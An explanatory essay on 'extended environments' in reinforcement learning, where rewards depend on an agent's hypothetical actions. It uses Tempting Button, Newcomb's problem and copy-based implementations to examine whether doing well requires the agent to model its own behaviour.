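# Does doing well in environments that simulate the agent require the agent to model its own behaviour?

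## What is being asked, and what must a reader know first?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from reward. An agent, usually a program, acts in an environment, which returns a number, the reward, that measures how well things are going. The agent then adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In the standard theory, the reward depends on what the agent has actually done. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) proposed a wider class of environments, in which the reward can also depend on what the agent would do in situations that never come up.

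Alexander and colleagues give the example of an obstacle course. In an ordinary course, spikes appear when a runner steps on a certain button, and a runner who spends enough time there will work out the connection. In the odd version, there is no button, and spikes appear if the runner would step on the button if there were one. A record of past steps and spikes might then show no pattern. They concluded that an agent needs some sort of self-reflection to perform well on average across many such courses, and that its score could therefore be used to measure self-reflection.

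A self-reflective agent, as the term is used here, acts partly on considerations of its own hypothetical behaviour. The natural way to build one is to give it a self-model, a separate internal component that predicts the agent's own actions and that the agent uses in choosing them. But a runner that never steps on buttons, out of habit or timidity, also sees no spikes, and it need not have considered its own behaviour. So the question is whether doing well across a broad range of these environments requires an agent to model its own behaviour, or only to behave in a way that the environments happen to reward.

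### Agents, environments and histories

At each turn the environment sends the agent a *percept*, which consists of a reward (a number) and an observation (a symbol from some finite set). The agent replies with an action, also from a finite set. The *history* is the sequence of percepts and actions so far. A *policy* is a function that gives the agent's action for every possible history, and in this theory the agent is its policy, written π. An *ordinary environment*, written μ, is a function that takes a history ending in an action and returns the next percept. Because its output depends only on that history, two agents with the same history get the same next percept.

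In this example, the environment is a corridor with a button. The first percept is (0, button). After the action "step", the environment returns (−1, spikes), and after "avoid", it returns (1, button). Suppose the agent's policy is to step unless an earlier reward was negative. The first three turns are as follows, where ⟨⟩ is the empty history.

| Turn | Percept (reward, observation) | Action |
|---|---|---|
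| 1 | x₁ = μ(⟨⟩) = (0, button) | y₁ = π(x₁) = step |
| 2 | x₂ = μ(x₁y₁) = (−1, spikes) | y₂ = π(x₁y₁x₂) = avoid |
| 3 | x₃ = μ(x₁y₁x₂y₂) = (1, button) | y₃ = π(x₁y₁x₂y₂x₃) = avoid |

The agent has a total reward of 0 at this point and will earn 1 on every later turn.

The policy determines more than the three actions in the table. For example, it gives "step" for the history whose only percept is (0, bare floor), which never occurs in this run. That "step" is a *hypothetical action*. An ordinary environment takes only the actual history as input, so it cannot use hypothetical actions. An extended environment also takes the policy as input, as if it could run a copy of the agent, so it can base the agent's reward on actions the agent never performs.

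The framework places no restrictions on how the agent works internally. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which lets both the agent and the environment behave probabilistically, allows the agent to be an algorithm that prints the digits of √e or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Two agents with the same policy count as one agent, even if one has an elaborate model of itself and the other is a lookup table. Any score that depends only on the policy will be the same for both, so we can't tell from the score whether an agent models its own behaviour.

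### How a learner improves from reward

Real programs cannot consult an ever-growing history at each turn. The usual design, as Alexander and colleagues describe it, has two separate operations. When acting, the agent uses the current observation and its memory to pick an action. When training, it updates its memory from a *transition*, which consists of the previous observation, the action taken, the reward received and the next observation.

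Q-learning is the textbook case of a *value-based learner*, an agent that estimates the reward to expect from each action and favours the actions with the highest estimates. It keeps a table with one entry, Q(o, a), for each pair of an observation o and an action a. The entry estimates the total future reward that will follow from taking a on seeing o, with later rewards counting for less. After a transition from o to a new observation o′, with reward r, the agent shifts one entry:

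Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(o′, ·) − Q(o, a)]

The term in square brackets is the error in the old estimate. It is the reward received, plus the best value available from the new observation discounted by γ, minus the old entry. The learning rate α sets how much of this error is added to the entry. Alexander and colleagues ran their Q-learner with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9.

A game from Legg and Hutter illustrates the rule. Someone tosses two coins, and before they land the player guesses whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. A right guess earns $1 and a wrong one earns nothing. The tosses are independent, so the agent needs only a single row of three entries, one for each guess. All three start at 0. The agent guesses 1 and wins, and the entry for 1 rises to 0.1. It guesses 1 again and loses, and the entry falls to 0.099. If the agent plays enough rounds and sometimes tries the other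 guesses, and α shrinks slowly, the entry for 1 approaches 5 and the other two approach 4.75. The agent ends up guessing 1, which is the best policy for fair coins. If the coins were strongly biased towards heads, the same rule would lead it to guess 2.

No step of this procedure works out what the agent would do in a different situation. The max term comes closest, since it looks up the best-valued action at o′, but o′ is an observation the agent has actually received. The table may well hold entries for other observations, and someone who could read it could predict what the agent would do on meeting them, but the agent never uses the entries that way. If a reward depends on what the agent would do in another room, the agent still credits the reward to its action in the current room.

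Such a learner does not necessarily fail wherever hypothetical actions matter, because training on the wrong explanation can still improve its policy.

### Scoring an agent over all environments

Saying that an agent does well "on average" requires a set of environments and a weight for each. Alexander and colleagues took theirs from Legg and Hutter, who started from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Reward represents the goals, and the remaining step is to combine the agent's performances across infinitely many environments into one number.

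The first step is to define performance in a single environment. An agent that earns 0.9 every turn has collected 90 after 100 turns. One that explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 a turn, has only 36, but it is ahead by turn 1,000. Which is better depends on how much the distant future counts. The common solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but someone must then choose the rate, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition rather than one for each rate. They instead admitted only environments where every reward is between 0 and 1 and the total over an infinite run can never exceed 1. The performance of an agent π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is then its expected total reward. (The corridor above, with its penalty of −1 and its endless rewards of 1, would need different rewards to qualify.) They also required the environment's probabilities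 to be computable, so that a computer could in principle run the test.

Infinitely many environments remain, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because they thought a good measure should reward agents for using Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In their example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58 next, but nobody considers 58 the intelligent answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a motive for their definition of intelligence.

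The measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K. For a string of bits, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string. A trillion zeros in a row have a low K, because a very short program can print them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a K close to a trillion, because there is no way to describe them much more briefly than by listing them. For an environment, K is the length of the shortest program that computes how it responds. Program length depends on the programming language, so Legg and Hutter fix a *reference machine*, a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer able to run any program), and measure all programs on that. An environment then gets the weight 2^(−K), and the agent's universal intelligence is

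Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

with the sum running over all the admissible environments.

The weights fall steeply as K rises. An environment with a K of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a K of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth. An agent can therefore fail in many complicated environments and still have a high Υ if it does well in the simple ones. The weight depends on K, not on difficulty, and a simple environment isn't necessarily easy. Legg and Hutter point out that a very intricate environment is as easy as possible if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. No program can compute K in general, so Υ is an ideal to approximate rather than a test anyone can run.

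The definition applies to extended environments almost unchanged. Any agent that can interact with an ordinary environment can interact with an extended one, so Alexander and colleagues replace the ordinary environments in the sum with suitably well-behaved extended ones and propose the result as a measure of self-reflection. In the theory, a claim about what it takes to do well "on average" is a claim about this weighted sum. It can be true even if an agent without any self-reflection does perfectly well in some extended environments.

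### From Newcomb's problem to the 2022 paper

Rewards that depend on what someone would do are older than reinforcement learning. The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take two boxes or only one of them, which is opaque. The other box visibly contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor forecast that the player would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor forecast that the player would take both. The player knows these rules and knows that the forecast has already been made.

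The argument for taking both boxes holds the contents fixed while the choice varies. The contents are already settled, and whatever they are, two boxes hold $1,000 more than one. The case for taking one box instead treats the choice as evidence about the contents, since people who take only one nearly always leave with $1,000,000. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever way the player chooses, one box yields p × $1,000,000 on average and two boxes yield (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one box has the higher average when p exceeds 0.5005.

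The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it from a mutual friend, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick introduced it to philosophers in a 1969 essay (Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008) and returned to it in 1974 and 1993. He reported that almost everyone finds the answer obvious, but that people split almost evenly over what it is.

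Alexander and colleagues turned the puzzle into a program. Their environment keeps a copy of the agent, trains it in step with the original, and uses the copy's choice as the prediction each round. An agent that always takes one box earns 1,000,000 a round, and an agent that always takes both earns 1,000. They do not claim to have solved the original problem, which depends on what the player knows, because a reinforcement learner is formally given no knowledge and can only learn patterns over many rounds. The standard learners they tried quickly settled on taking only the opaque box. So in at least one environment that contains a copy of the agent, ordinary reward-seeking is enough to do well.

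The first preprint is dated 13 October 2021. Three of its four authors worked at the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission and the fourth at the software company KX. Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2022) submitted the paper to the journal of the Artificial General Intelligence Society in July 2022 and published it there under the same title on 3 November.

The versions report different evidence. The preprint and a shorter revision of it both report a test on 25 small extended environments, weighted equally, as a rough stand-in for the ideal average. The journal version drops that test and reports two experiments that combine extended environments with CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. In that version, Alexander and colleagues call their example environments far too simplistic to serve as good practical benchmarks. They also weakened one of their claims.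 According to the 2021 abstract, a simple modification of the agent "experimentally seems to increase self-reflection"; according to the 2022 abstract, the same modification seems to increase some standard agents' performance in a certain type of extended environment. The central claim, that good average performance requires self-reflection, is worded identically in both abstracts.

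## How can an environment respond to what an agent would do?

An obstacle course can respond to what a runner would have done only if it has some way of finding that out. The formal definition provides one by giving the environment the agent's whole policy. An *extended environment* computes each percept from the policy π and the history together:

x₁ = μ(π, ⟨⟩)

xₙ₊₁ = μ(π, x₁y₁ … xₙyₙ)

The agent works as before and still receives only percepts. Any ordinary environment also counts as an extended environment, one whose output never varies with π.

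The environment can evaluate π on any number of histories before it returns a percept, and none of these evaluations appears in the actual history. Alexander and colleagues note that the history is technically redundant as an input. The environment and π are both deterministic, so anyone who has π and the number of turns can work out everything that has happened so far. They keep the history in the definition to make the similarity to ordinary environments clear. Real programs also often behave randomly, in which case the policy no longer determines the history.

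Rewinding would not give an ordinary environment the same information, because it resets the course but not the agent's memory. The environment could show the runner a button, record whether the runner steps on it, then restore the course and continue with bare floor. But the runner would still remember the button, and the memory might change what the runner does on the bare floor. Alexander and colleagues give this as the reason backtracking is no substitute for simulation. In terms of the definition, after rewinding, the environment gets the agent's action on a history that includes the button episode. An extended environment can run a copy of the agent past the button while the agent itself meets only bare floor.

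### Tempting Button

Tempting Button is a version of the odd obstacle course with exact rules. On each turn, the agent is in a room that has a button with probability 25%. The rewards are as follows.

| Room | Agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Button | pushes it | 1 |
| Button | does not push it | −1 |
| No button | would push a button if there were one | −1 |
| No button | would not push a button if there were one | 1 |

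In a room without a button, the agent's actual action makes no difference. The environment takes the real history h, replaces its last observation with "button" to get a new history h′, and evaluates π(h′) to find what the agent would have done if there had been a button. If the result is "push", the agent loses a point.

An agent that always pushes averages 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × (−1) = −0.5 a turn, while one that never pushes averages 0.25 × (−1) + 0.75 × 1 = +0.5. Yet each push seems harmless, because it brings an immediate reward of 1 and has no effect on which rooms come next. The penalty comes in the rooms without a button, where the environment evaluates the same policy. The four standard learners that Alexander and colleagues tried all finished with negative average rewards.

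They conclude that the agent's best interest is to commit never to push. That is the better of the two simple policies, but their formula allows a higher score. The observations come from a pseudo-random sequence that is part of the environment and doesn't depend on the agent. A policy that contains this sequence can count the percepts in the history to find the current turn, look up whether that turn really has a button, and push only if it does.

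Suppose the sequence starts bare, bare, button. On turn 2 the room is bare, so the environment evaluates the policy on a two-percept history that ends in "button". The policy does not push in that history, because turn 2 has no real button, and the agent receives a reward of 1. On turn 3 the agent sees a button and pushes it, again for a reward of 1. This agent earns 1 on every turn, twice the average of an agent that never pushes.

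A pseudo-random sequence comes from a finite program, so a computable policy can contain it, although a learner might never find such a policy. If the observations were truly random, no policy could contain the sequence. A history ending in "button" would then be real with probability 25% and hypothetical with probability 75%, so pushing would bring −0.5 on average and not pushing +0.5, regardless of the earlier history. Never pushing is therefore the best policy for an agent that can't tell real buttons from hypothetical ones. The agent that earns 1 a turn tells them apart using knowledge of the environment rather than of itself.

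### Altered histories and altered agents

In most of the other examples, the environment compares the agent's action with the action a copy of the agent would take in altered circumstances. It rewards the agent if the two actions match and penalises it if they don't (1 and −1 in the published formulas). These examples differ in how they alter the circumstances. Suppose the agent's history so far is x₁y₁x₂y₂x₃, and let x′ stand for the percept x with its reward set to 0.

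| Environment | What the copy receives |
|---|---|
| Ignore Rewards | x₁′y₁x₂′y₂x₃′ |
| Reverse History | x₃y₂x₂y₁x₁ |
| Incentivize Learning Rate | x₁y₁x₂y₂x₃, but the copy has half the agent's learning rate |
| Limited Memory | only the most recent turns, such as x₂y₂x₃ |
| False Memories | some invented turns, then x₁y₁x₂y₂x₃ |

In Ignore Rewards, the agent does well if it acts as it would have if every reward so far had been 0. For example, an agent with two actions, a and b, might play b if its latest reward was 1 and a otherwise.

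| Turn | Latest reward | Agent's action | Copy's action, with rewards at 0 | Next reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a | a | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | b | a | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | a | a | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | b | a | −1 |

The agent goes on alternating and averages 0. An agent that played a regardless would earn 1 every turn.

Alexander and colleagues call this environment quasi-paradoxical. An agent might guess the rule and ignore rewards for as long as they fit the guess, so it would be ignoring rewards because of its rewards. The formula still gives a definite result, since the environment only compares two actions. Every reward in the altered history is 0, which doesn't fit the guess, because the real environment gives only 1 or −1 after the first percept. The copy would therefore drop the guess, and the agent would lose a point whenever the copy then acted differently from the agent.

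The everyday phrase "reward the agent for ignoring rewards" has other meanings, and Alexander and colleagues programmed two of them. One takes "reward" to mean only positive rewards, not punishments. The other compares the agent's nth action with the nth action it would take in an environment where every reward is 0. In that version the copy chooses its own actions throughout a separate run, whereas in the main version the copy's history contains the agent's real actions with the rewards changed.

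Reverse History gives the copy the same events in the opposite order. A history begins and ends with a percept, so its reversal is also a history and the policy has an action for it. On the first turn there is nothing to reverse, and every agent earns 1. After that, it is hard to imagine what playing well would be like for a person. Alexander and colleagues consider an experimenter who rewards a test subject for speaking backwards. The subject might learn to imitate backward speech, but would still be acting as someone for whom time runs forwards. They allow that humans may be unable to do well in this environment, but they don't intend their measure to be limited to human levels of self-reflection.

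Incentivize Learning Rate runs a copy of the agent with a different learning rate on the agent's real history. If the agent is a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1, the environment computes what a Q-learner with a rate of 0.05 would do after the same events. The copy's estimates have moved less in response to each reward, so it may still favour an action that the agent has given up. Alexander and colleagues suggest that such environments could give agents an incentive to learn about their own internal mechanisms.

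This environment fits the definition poorly, because a policy has no learning rate, and two programs with different learning rates can compute the same policy. The 2021 preprint acknowledges that the environment needs a more practical framework than the formal one. The journal version assumes that some function can read the learning rate from an agent's program and another can change it, and is deliberately vague about what the change involves. But the same paper counts an extended environment as computable only if it responds identically to all programs that compute the same policy, and an environment that depends on learning rates isn't guaranteed to do so.

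Self Recognition tests an agent's predictions of itself more directly. The observations encode statements such as "If this observation were 0, you would take action 1", and the agent earns its reward by deciding whether each statement is true.

### A copy as the other party

The copy can also act within the environment. In Crying Baby, an example from the preprint, the agent plays a parent who decides each turn whether to feed a baby, and a copy of the agent plays the baby. The parent gets a reward of 1 when the baby laughs and −1 when it cries.

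The baby has a nutrition level between 0 and 9, which starts at 5, rises by one when the parent feeds the baby and falls by one when the parent doesn't. The copy of the agent that plays the baby observes whether it has just been fed, and it laughs or cries. The environment trains the copy with a reward of 1 if the level is between 3 and 7, and −1 otherwise. The parent can't see the nutrition level, only the laughter or crying, which depends on how an agent like itself behaves in the baby's position.

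The program represents both "feed" and "laugh" as 0, and both "withhold food" and "cry" as 1. An agent that always outputs 0 therefore feeds a baby that always laughs, and the agent earns 1 a turn. The third feed takes the nutrition level to 8, and from then on the baby's reward is −1, but the baby is a copy of an agent that doesn't respond to rewards, so it goes on laughing. An agent that always outputs 1 starves a baby that always cries. Alexander and colleagues admit that the example grossly oversimplifies parents and children, but they use it to show how a single agent can fill all the roles in an environment that would otherwise need several agents.

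Extended environments address a problem that the AI researchers José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe raised about measures like Legg and Hutter's. If an ordinary environment contains another intelligent agent, the environment's program has to include that agent's program. This makes the environment complex, so the measures give it very little weight, and social situations count for almost nothing in the agent's score. An extended environment can leave out the other party's program because the agent under test supplies it.

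Alexander's *Extended subdomains* proves a general version of this. For any procedure that builds a test out of a given agent, such as "play this game with that agent as your partner", the theorem gives a single extended test, about as complex as the procedure, in which the partner is a copy of whichever agent takes the test. In his example, the agent plays paper-rock-scissors against a copy of itself, and the environment trains the copy twice after each move. The program is some 10 or 20 lines long.

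Alexander answers the objection that playing with your own clone isn't social by arguing that what an agent does depends on its experience as well as its program. A copy with 50 years of random training could play chess quite differently from the original. This reply works for agents that learn, but not for an agent that always makes the same move, because its clone would make that move too.

### Histories that could never happen

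The altered histories in these examples can contain actions that the agent would not have taken. Alexander and colleagues call a history *possible* for an agent if every action in it is the one the agent's policy gives for the history up to that point, and *impossible* otherwise. The definition depends only on the actions, so a history can be possible for an agent even if no environment ever produces its percepts.

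Tempting Button uses only histories that are possible for the agent, because it changes only the last observation and the agent took all the recorded actions before that. (Alexander and colleagues describe Newcomb-like decision processes, a class other researchers introduced in 2021, as restricted to changes of this kind.) Ignore Rewards can use impossible histories. On turn 3 of the run above, the copy receives a history in which the agent played a and then b while every reward was 0, but this agent plays b only after a reward of 1.

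Two agents are *traditionally equivalent* if they act alike on every history that is possible for either of them. An ordinary environment cannot distinguish two such agents, because it sends both the same first percept, both respond with the same action, and their histories stay identical from then on. They therefore get the same total reward and the same score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

Alexander and colleagues prove that an extended environment can separate them. Their environment has one observation, o, and two actions, a and b. Before the first turn, it evaluates the agent's policy on a history consisting of the percept (0, o), the action b, and the percept (0, o) again. The agent's first percept carries a reward of 1 if the policy's next action is a, and 0 otherwise. All later rewards are 0.

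Suppose one agent always plays a, and a second plays a except on that one history, where it plays b. The history records b as the response to an opening percept of (0, o), but both agents would have played a there, so the history is impossible for both. They differ only on this history, which makes them traditionally equivalent. In the environment, both play a on every turn, yet the first agent's total is 1 and the second's is 0. The environment fixes these totals before either agent acts.

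The two agents' overall scores, which are weighted sums over all extended environments, can also differ. Alexander and colleagues prove this by choosing a reference machine that gives almost all the weight to an environment like this one, though they call such a machine unreasonable. The proof shows that actions on impossible histories can affect an agent's score, but not how much they matter under a more natural weighting.

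They nevertheless take the result to suggest that doing well on average requires an agent to reflect even on what it would do after an action it would never take. The proof involves no reflection. The agent that earns 1 plays action a regardless of the history, and it succeeds because its policy happens to specify the right action for a history it will never encounter. The reality check also relies on the difference between possible and impossible histories, since it changes an agent's behaviour only on impossible ones.

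### Running the environments on real learners

The definition assumes that an environment can feed any history to the policy and read off an action. Real learners take in a history only through training, so the environment can determine what a learner would do after a hypothetical history only by training it on that history. Training the real agent this way would change the behaviour the environment needs to measure.

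Alexander and colleagues therefore give the environment an *agent class*, a template from which a program can create any number of untrained copies of the agent. The environment can train these copies in any way without changing the real agent's memory. In Ignore Rewards, the environment creates one copy at the start, and each turn then runs as follows.

1. The agent chooses an action.
2. The environment gets the copy's action for the same observation.
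3. It sets the reward to 1 if the two actions match and to −1 if they don't.
4. It trains the copy on the agent's actual action, but with a reward of 0. The agent trains on the same transition with the true reward.

Each turn adds one transition to the end of the altered history, just as it does to the real one. Everything the copy has learned therefore remains valid, and the copy always has the right training for the next comparison. A run of 100,000 turns needs about 100,000 extra training steps, so the copy takes roughly as much computation as the agent itself.

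In Reverse History, the environment can't keep its copy of the agent up to date by training it only on each new event. The reversed history starts with the newest percept, so the environment would have to go back and train the copy on the new event before the earlier ones, and the order of training matters. Suppose a Q-learner's entry for some action starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and there are no future rewards to consider. A reward of 1 followed by a reward of 0 takes the entry to 0.1 and then to 0.09. If the order is reversed, the entry stays at 0 and then rises to 0.1.

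The environment therefore has to create a fresh copy every turn and train it on the whole reversed history. A history with n percepts contains n − 1 transitions, so 100,000 turns require 100,000 × 99,999 / 2, or about 5 billion, training steps.

The first version of the paper's software library followed the formal definition closely and was slow. Alexander and colleagues feared that many environments could not be converted to the faster design, but 23 of the 25 could. The exceptions were Reverse History and an environment based on déjà vu, which inserts new events into the middle of the earlier training sequence.

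An environment with access to the agent's class can also respond to more than the agent's policy. The library's Runtime Inspector rewards agents for acting quickly, and uses Python's debugger to count the steps their code takes. Two programs with the same policy can therefore get different rewards, which is impossible in an extended environment as the theory defines it. Human players have no class to provide. Alexander notes that even a perfect genetic clone would not be enough, because a person's choices also depend on a lifetime of learning.

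The method relies on the copy doing what the agent would have done, and randomness can prevent this. For example, an agent that chooses between two actions by tossing a coin ignores its rewards, but its copy in Ignore Rewards tosses a separate coin. The two therefore match only half the time, and the agent's average reward is 0.

To rule this out, Alexander and colleagues require agents to be *semi-deterministic*: any two copies created in the same run of a program must act identically in that run if they have had identical training. Agents can still make random choices. For example, the program can generate a list of random numbers at the start that all copies can read but not change. If the number of transitions a copy has trained on determines which number it reads next, the coin-tossing agent and its copy always get the same tosses. The agent may behave differently in another run, which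 would have a new list. Alexander and colleagues had to modify the standard learners they tested to meet this requirement.

Shared storage causes a different kind of failure. Suppose an agent and its copies read and write the same file on disk. When the environment runs a copy to see what the agent would do, the copy may change the file and so change what the agent does next.

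## How does the argument get from good performance to self-modelling?

An agent in an extended environment receives only percepts, which need not reveal what its copies did. Alexander and colleagues argue that to do well on average under these conditions, an agent has to consider its own behaviour. Their argument takes up a few sentences of the abstract and introduction, and comes to four steps:

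1. In an extended environment, rewards and observations can depend on the agent's hypothetical actions.
2. Good performance usually requires attention to whatever the environment's outputs depend on.
3. If an agent takes no account of its hypothetical actions, outputs that depend on them will often seem random to it.
4. So an agent that performs well on average across many extended environments must reflect on its own hypothetical behaviour.

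The first step restates the definition, so the argument depends on the steps about attention and randomness. Each of those contains a hedge ("usually", "often") that the conclusion lacks. Alexander and colleagues call self-reflection "necessary" in the abstract, but write in the closing pages that the agent needs to self-reflect "to some degree". In the shorter revision of the preprint, they described the necessity claim as their "conviction" when they used it to justify the test on 25 environments.

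Alexander and colleagues prove that an agent's actions on impossible histories can change its score, but they do not prove that doing well requires an agent to model its own behaviour. The higher-scoring agent in their proof does not reflect on itself. The paper defines "self-reflective" only informally, and the word appears in none of its theorems.

### Looking inside the box

Alexander and colleagues support the argument with an analogy to a game whose mechanics depend on the contents of a box, which change from one playthrough to the next. The player may look inside without penalty, and looking doesn't affect how the game behaves. Players who look clearly have an advantage over players who don't. In an extended environment, the mechanics depend on the player instead of a box, so an agent could gain an advantage by examining itself.

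Looking gives a player an advantage, but it isn't necessary, since a player who never looks may still guess well. The analogy does show a real difficulty for a learner, though, which Tempting Button illustrates. In a room without a button, that environment takes a point from an agent that would have pushed one and gives a point to an agent that wouldn't have. Suppose a learner passes through four such rooms while it is still trying things out, so that its disposition towards buttons keeps changing.

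| Room | Agent's action | Would it have pushed a button? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | wait | yes | −1 |
| Bare | wait | no | 1 |
| Bare | walk | yes | −1 |
| Bare | walk | no | 1 |

The rewards look random given only the room and the action. The column about the button explains them completely, but it appears in no percept. An agent that could work out what it would have done could add that column to its records and discover the rule, so examining itself would give it much the same information as looking in the box.

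However, an agent that stops to examine itself loses reward in the library's Runtime Inspector, which rewards quick responses. The formal theory ignores running time, and its environments depend only on the agent's policy. In the theory, self-examination can therefore affect reward only by changing what the agent does, or would do, after some history.

Looking in the box also helps only if the player then plays differently. The player's new moves don't change what is in the box, so the player has to adapt to anything unwelcome there. The agent's new actions, however, are part of the policy that the environment responds to, so an agent that finds in itself a disposition that hurts its performance may be able to get rid of it.

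(In the formal definition, strictly speaking, a policy never changes, because it already specifies what the agent will do after every possible course of learning. A learner can change its current disposition, meaning what it would do now if it met a button, given what it has learned so far.)

### Predicting a policy and choosing one

Giving a perfect self-model that only makes forecasts to an agent that pushes every button does not improve its score. On bare floor, the agent predicts that it would push a button if there were one, and correctly expects to lose a point. It can predict every penalty but still averages −0.5 a turn, because only a change in its disposition would remove the penalty. An agent that has no self-model but avoids buttons out of timidity averages +0.5.

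Choosing the better disposition doesn't require predicting the current one either. Anyone who knows the rules of Tempting Button can work out the averages for always pushing and never pushing without knowing what the agent currently tends to do. The comparison requires a model of how the environment responds to each policy, and the agent then needs a way to adopt the better one. A self-model is more useful earlier, when the agent doesn't know the rules and needs the missing column to find them.

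An accurate self-model can support the wrong choice. Suppose the agent is at a button and correctly predicts that it will push buttons in future whatever it does now. It treats the penalties on bare floor as fixed and compares a reward of 1 for pushing with −1 for not pushing, so it pushes. It reasons the same way at every button, which makes its prediction come true.

A policy is *ratifiable* if it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. In Tempting Button, always pushing is ratifiable but never pushing is not. An agent that never pushes already earns 1 on every bare floor, and with that held fixed, pushing a real button would earn it two more points. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that a value-based learner cannot converge to a policy that isn't ratifiable. If the rooms in Tempting Button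 come up at random, such a learner therefore cannot settle on never pushing, even though that is the better of the two policies.

The obstacle here is that the learner compares actions while treating its policy as given, and a better forecast of the policy would not change that. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies more directly, instead of only learning the values of actions in an environment they assume to be fixed.

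### From "usually" to "necessary"

An agent doesn't need to attend to what the outputs depend on if something it can already see varies in the same way. This is why standard learners had no trouble with the version of Newcomb's problem that Alexander and colleagues programmed. The copy was trained the same way as the agent and receives the same observation, so it makes the same choice. To the agent, this is an ordinary choice between a large payment and a small one.

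An older experiment provides similar evidence. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested unmodified learning algorithms on versions of Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. In both, the algorithms learned the action with the highest expected utility. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning maximises expected cumulative reward, which is close to expected utility in these settings.

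Tempting Button is harder because the agent's action on bare floor doesn't show what it would do at a button. But the outputs still need not seem random. For example, an agent that always pushes loses exactly one point in every bare room. Once a learner's disposition has settled, its rewards follow a simple pattern that it can predict without referring to itself.

This holds for any fixed policy, as a short derivation from the definitions shows. Take an extended environment μ and a policy π, and define a new environment by

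μ_π(h) = μ(π, h),

where h is any history ending in an action, or the empty history. Since π is now built in, the output of μ_π depends only on the history, so μ_π is an ordinary environment. The agent's run in μ_π is identical to its run in μ. If the agent and the extended environment are both computable, so is μ_π, and its shortest program is at most slightly longer than the programs for μ and π put together. An agent therefore never meets a sequence of percepts that an ordinary environment could not have produced.

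So "random" here can only mean hard for a particular agent to predict. A powerful enough predictor could find the pattern as a fact about the world without connecting that pattern to itself. It would have to work out the relevant parts of π from experience. An agent with access to its own program already has those parts, so it has less to learn, and possibly far less if π is complicated.

An agent can still predict well without doing well. For the agent that always pushes, the matching ordinary environment is one where pushing a button gives a reward of 1 and a bare floor gives a reward of -1. This describes everything the agent will experience, and pushing is the best policy in it. The description is wrong only about what would happen if the agent had a different policy.

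Suppose, all the same, that attention to hypothetical actions is essential in many extended environments. Whether it is then necessary for a good average depends on how much those environments weigh. Let p be their share of the total weight. Take the best agent that never considers its hypothetical actions, and suppose it averages b in those environments and g in all the others. Its overall average is

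(1 − p) · g + p · b.

The necessity claim holds only if this number is below the threshold for good performance. If that threshold is 0.5, g is 0.8, b is 0 and p is 0.2, the agent averages 0.64, so it performs well without reflecting. With the same threshold, g and b, the claim is true only when p exceeds 0.375. The other environments include all the ordinary ones, which also count as extended environments and in which hypothetical actions make no difference.

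Alexander and colleagues give no values for these quantities, and p depends on the choice of reference machine. They also leave open how low b is, which matters just as much. The formula uses the best agent that doesn't reflect, not a typical one. Even if such agents often find the outputs confusing, b may not be low, because a confused agent can still behave in the way the environment rewards. In Tempting Button, for example, a habit of avoiding buttons earns an agent +0.5 a turn.

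### What "model its own behaviour" can mean

The strength of the conclusion also depends on what counts as modelling. In the weakest sense, an agent models its own behaviour if its policy's hypothetical actions happen to be the ones the environments reward. One environment in the library, Determinism Inspector, calls the agent's action function more than once and rewards the agent if the answer stays the same. Any program that makes no random choices will pass, even if it contains nothing like a description of itself.

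Training can also be designed to produce a suitable policy. *Pseudo-visibility*, by Alexander and Pedersen, describes a mechanic for computer games in which characters such as guards pretend not to see certain players. During training, the environment runs a copy of the guard with the player made invisible, and penalises the real guard for acting differently from the copy. A guard may still react if it judges the penalty worth accepting, for example to protect a treasure. The penalties can teach the guard when to ignore a player, but the training scheme doesn't require the guard to have a component that predicts what it would do if it could not see that player.

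In a more demanding sense, an agent models its own behaviour if information about its policy can be recovered from it. Every program literally meets this condition, whatever its score, because anyone who has the program can run it on a hypothetical history and see what it does. Extended environments rely on this. To separate good agents from bad ones, the condition must require something more, for instance that the agent's internal processing on bare floor already carries information about what it would do at a button.

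In the most demanding sense of self-modelling, the agent has an explicit self-model and uses it to choose its actions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) discusses a theoretical agent of this kind, called Self-AIXI. It judges its present options by using its self-model to predict what it will do later and its environment-model to predict what will follow. It does not search a large tree of possible future actions and their results, as planning programs often do. The paper suggests that people may plan in a similar way, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

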